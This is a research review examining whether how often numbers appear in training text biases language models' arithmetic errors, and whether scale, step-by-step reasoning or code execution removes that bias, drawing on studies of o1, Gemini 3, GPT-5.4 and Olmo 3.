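Studies of repeated training suggest that relying on a single random seed is risky. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Most developed similarly, but a few were clear outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds, although its effects on other tasks were stable.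 *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that some cognitive biases nearly vanished with certain fine-tuning seeds, but averaging over seeds recovered the overall pattern.

Using small models would keep the amount of computation manageable. Chan and colleagues trained each of their 163-million-parameter models in about two hours on four Nvidia H100 processors. At that rate, training models on each of the four versions with 15 seeds would take about 480 processor-hours.

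## Whether larger models and step-by-step reasoning remove the effect

Most of the evidence that number frequencies affect errors comes from small models that answer without first writing out any steps. The best models of late 2026 are much larger, can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and can use a program to calculate. The effect might disappear once a model calculates reliably, or it might remain only on harder questions, where the calculation still fails.

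Researchers have a similar dispute about reasoning models in general, which developers train to write out working before they answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that these models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text and that the written steps mainly help them find something suitable. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some of the best-known evidence against AI reasoning as the result of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Neither was discussing number frequencies, but if Kambhampati is right, the training text should still affect answers however much working a model writes.

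### Stronger evidence, same prior

Better calculation gives a model stronger evidence about the answer but does not necessarily change its prior. Suppose the correct first digit is 9 and the prior favours 1 over 9 by a ratio of 6.6 to 1, as under Benford's law. The table shows how often the model wrongly writes 1 if the software draws digits at random according to their probabilities.

| Evidence for 9 over 1 | Wrong 1s if both digits are equally common | Wrong 1s under Benford's law |
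|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.10% | 0.66% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.010% | 0.066% |

With evidence of 1,000 to 1 for the correct digit, the prior still makes the mistake more than six times as likely, but the model makes it only about once in 150 attempts. Greedy decoding would remove the mistake. Both sides could therefore be partly right, because errors may become very rare but still lean towards common digits. An accuracy score of 99% cannot show whether the remaining errors lean this way.

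### The test of OpenAI's o1

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their earlier tests of GPT-4 on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They compared questions with likely answers to questions with unlikely ones in four tasks: decoding shift ciphers such as rot-13, decoding Pig Latin, swapping certain words with the ones before them, and reversing a list of words.

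o1 did better on likely answers in all four tasks. On the ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. OpenAI hides o1's working but discloses how many tokens it contains, and o1 tended to use more of them when the answer was unlikely.

With o1, the advantage of common tasks over rare ones mostly disappeared. One of the five pairs of tasks was arithmetic and compared applying a common linear function, like the Celsius conversion, with applying a rare one. GPT-4 could often do the common version but always got the rare one wrong. o1 had similar accuracy on both and used almost the same number of tokens for each.

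However, McCoy and colleagues did not try harder arithmetic. When they made two of the other tasks harder, o1 again did better on the common version of each. It was better at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse order when every word began with the same letter. It also decoded the common rot-13 cipher better than the rare rot-12, but only when the answers were not highly probable. These results support the view that the effect becomes limited to harder questions.

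The researchers suggest two ways probability could still influence a reasoning model. The model generates each step of its working as text, so the steps may drift towards common wording. The model may also favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a more probable answer.

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of this test on models from 2025 or 2026, and o1 is out of date. The closest study is *CipherBank* (2025), which included reasoning models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Models generally decoded familiar text, such as lines from Shakespeare, better than private data without recognisable patterns. The two kinds of text may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of matched sentences would be.

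A language model can reason correctly step by step and still give a wrong answer. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". Its written reasoning was correct, but it answered "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first nonsense word with an English word. A correct number in the reasoning could similarly be replaced by a more common one in the answer. However, GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and one example does not show how common such errors are.

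### Three model families in 2026

The August 2026 evaluation in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on Number Cookbook, a set of basic tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. It ran Gemini with both minimal and high reasoning. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary lengths | Longer numbers | Gap |
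|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 | 1.4 |

More reasoning almost closed Gemini's gap between ordinary and longer numbers. Most of the narrowing came from better results on longer numbers, but about six points came from worse results on ordinary ones. More reasoning also raised average tokens per request from 293 to 6,247.

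The evaluation varied the length of numbers, not their frequency at a given length. Longer numbers are rarer but also need more steps, and step-by-step reasoning could help with both problems. For example, adding 863 and 748 column by column means computing 3 + 8, then 6 + 4 + 1, then 8 + 7 + 1. Each step is short and uses only very common numbers. The improvement therefore fits both the view that models learn rare numbers less well and the view that errors come from faulty procedures.

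Reasoning did not help on every test. On the arithmetic questions of NumericBench, a second test, Gemini scored 77.0% with minimal reasoning and 77.2% with high reasoning. On the school maths problems of GSM-Symbolic, its score rose from 26.4% to 78.2% with more reasoning, but the first figure looks implausibly low for such a capable model. Claude scored higher on a version of these problems with an added clause (85.5%) than on the main version (75.7%), although the addition should make them harder. Answer formatting may have affected some of these scores.

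### Larger numbers or changed wording?

Długosz and colleagues tested whether models did worse on GSM-Symbolic because of its larger numbers or because they depended on familiar wording. They tried four new prompt formats on the eight models whose accuracy had changed significantly. Two formats reworded the worked examples in ordinary language, and one of these used headed sections. The other two asked the model to write a Python function, which the researchers then ran to get the answer.

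Five of the eight models showed no significant difference between the original problems and the variants in any of the new formats, so their earlier drop in accuracy seems to have depended on the prompt. Larger numbers significantly lowered accuracy in four models with the original prompt, six with the simple rewording and five with the headed sections, but in none with either code format.

A model that writes code has to understand the problem and copy its numbers into the program, but it doesn't have to calculate. Larger numbers therefore probably caused errors mostly during calculation, at least for numbers of the size found in school problems. Frequency could still play a role, because rare numbers could make the calculation itself less reliable. A small effect may also fail to reach statistical significance. All the models were older open ones with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

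### Written working after post-training

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through three stages of post-training. The study gave each version 384 two-, four- or six-digit addition problems, asking once for only the answer and once for step-by-step working. For each version, the table covers the problems on which it finished both responses.

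| Latest stage of training | Answer only | With working | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 |
| Preferences between responses | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. It was not significantly larger than the gain after the first stage, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning made step-by-step working more helpful. The final version also often failed to stop writing and finished both responses on only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems.

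A swapping experiment gives better evidence that the working itself improved. All three versions answered more accurately when given the final version's working than when given working from either of the other two. The final version also used what it had written. In a separate test, blocking its attention to the passages where it had worked out and then applied a carry changed the relevant digit more often than blocking random passages did.

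#### Had the model seen the sums before?

The study also searched 2.6 million records of public post-training data for the test equations, of which there were 98 distinct ones at each length. It found 76 of the two-digit equations, one four-digit equation and no six-digit equations. The three versions still answered between 60% and 73% of six-digit problems correctly, so they cannot have simply recalled those equations from post-training.

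The search did not cover the pretraining corpus. The models almost always got the two-digit sums right, but those sums were both the easiest and the most likely to appear in the data, so the search cannot show whether exposure helped.

The single four-digit match was 9999 + 1 = 10000. Sums like this, in which a carry runs through every column, were the easiest group, with accuracy between 96.8% and 100%, even though they should be hard for a model that checks only the next column. Sums with digits that misleadingly suggest a long carry were the hardest, at 65.6% to 73.8%. Familiar patterns and round answers may explain the high accuracy on the easiest group, but the study did not test this.

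### Research mathematics and long addition

Models have improved very quickly at advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems whose answers software can check, the best score for 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress across AI over the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem.

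Such results are clearly possible despite any remaining effect of number frequencies. But they are weak evidence about digit bias, because a proof may contain hardly any long calculations, and a model can check a numerical answer several times before giving it.

In February 2026, *AI-rithmetic* reported that leading models of 2025 still had trouble adding long numbers. The researchers asked the models to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. It made errors only when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

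GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which matches its three-digit tokens. This suggests that tokenization affected its errors, because random numbers of neighbouring lengths should be about equally familiar to the model. Carries and misalignment did not explain 37% of GPT-5's errors. Counting how often each digit appears as a wrong digit in those answers would be a simple test for digit bias in a large model, since the digits in the questions were nearly evenly distributed.

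### Gone, or hidden by checking?

A high score can mean that a model no longer has the bias or that it corrects the resulting mistakes. Suppose a model's first attempt is wrong 10% of the time when the right answer is a common number and 20% when it is a rare one. If the model then checks its work and corrects 95% of its mistakes, the final error rates are 0.5% and 1%. The difference has shrunk from ten percentage points to half a point, but the first attempts are as biased as before.

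The number of tokens a model uses can reveal such a difference. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second task. But token counts are an imperfect measure, because rare words and long numbers can take more tokens to write even when the model makes no mistakes.

Comparing first attempts with final answers would be more direct. Researchers could match questions for length and carries, vary only how common the right answer is in training text, and record the first result in the model's working. If neither accuracy nor token use depended on how common the answer was, the effect would be gone for those questions. If the final answers were equally accurate but the first results were not, checking would be hiding the effect. Outside researchers can run this test on open models,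 but Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw working.

Even a model that has learned the right method may keep some bias. This happened with the small models that Chan and colleagues trained to compare countries.

### Where the effect could still matter

Number frequencies are most likely to matter when a model answers without reasoning. Developers have a strong incentive to limit reasoning, because the high reasoning setting used 21 times as many tokens in the Gemini 3 tests. A service that extracts or adds up millions of figures may therefore run a model with little or no reasoning, when its answers rest on the weakest evidence.

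Estimates are another likely case. If a user asks how many people attended an event or how long a repair will take, there may be no calculation and no exact answer for a program to check, so the prior can strongly influence the answer. There is little evidence about the size of this effect in current models, and it would be hard to separate from sensible rounding.

Calculators and code remove most of the arithmetic, but the model still has to copy numbers into the program and often copy the result out. In the examples Shao and colleagues printed, small models sometimes replaced a digit with a 1 while copying. Gemini 2.5 Pro also miscopied some results from its own code, but *AI-rithmetic* does not report whether the wrong digits were common ones. Software that inserts the program's result directly into the answer would avoid the second copying step.

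No study has measured how many of a current model's errors come from number frequencies, but the model's total error rate sets an upper limit. GPT-5.4 answered 3.2% of the main GSM-Symbolic problems incorrectly, so eliminating the effect of number frequency could raise its score by at most 3.2 percentage points. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning had a 36.6% error rate on longer numbers, so its limit there is 36.6 points, although faulty carries and misaligned digits may account for many of those errors.
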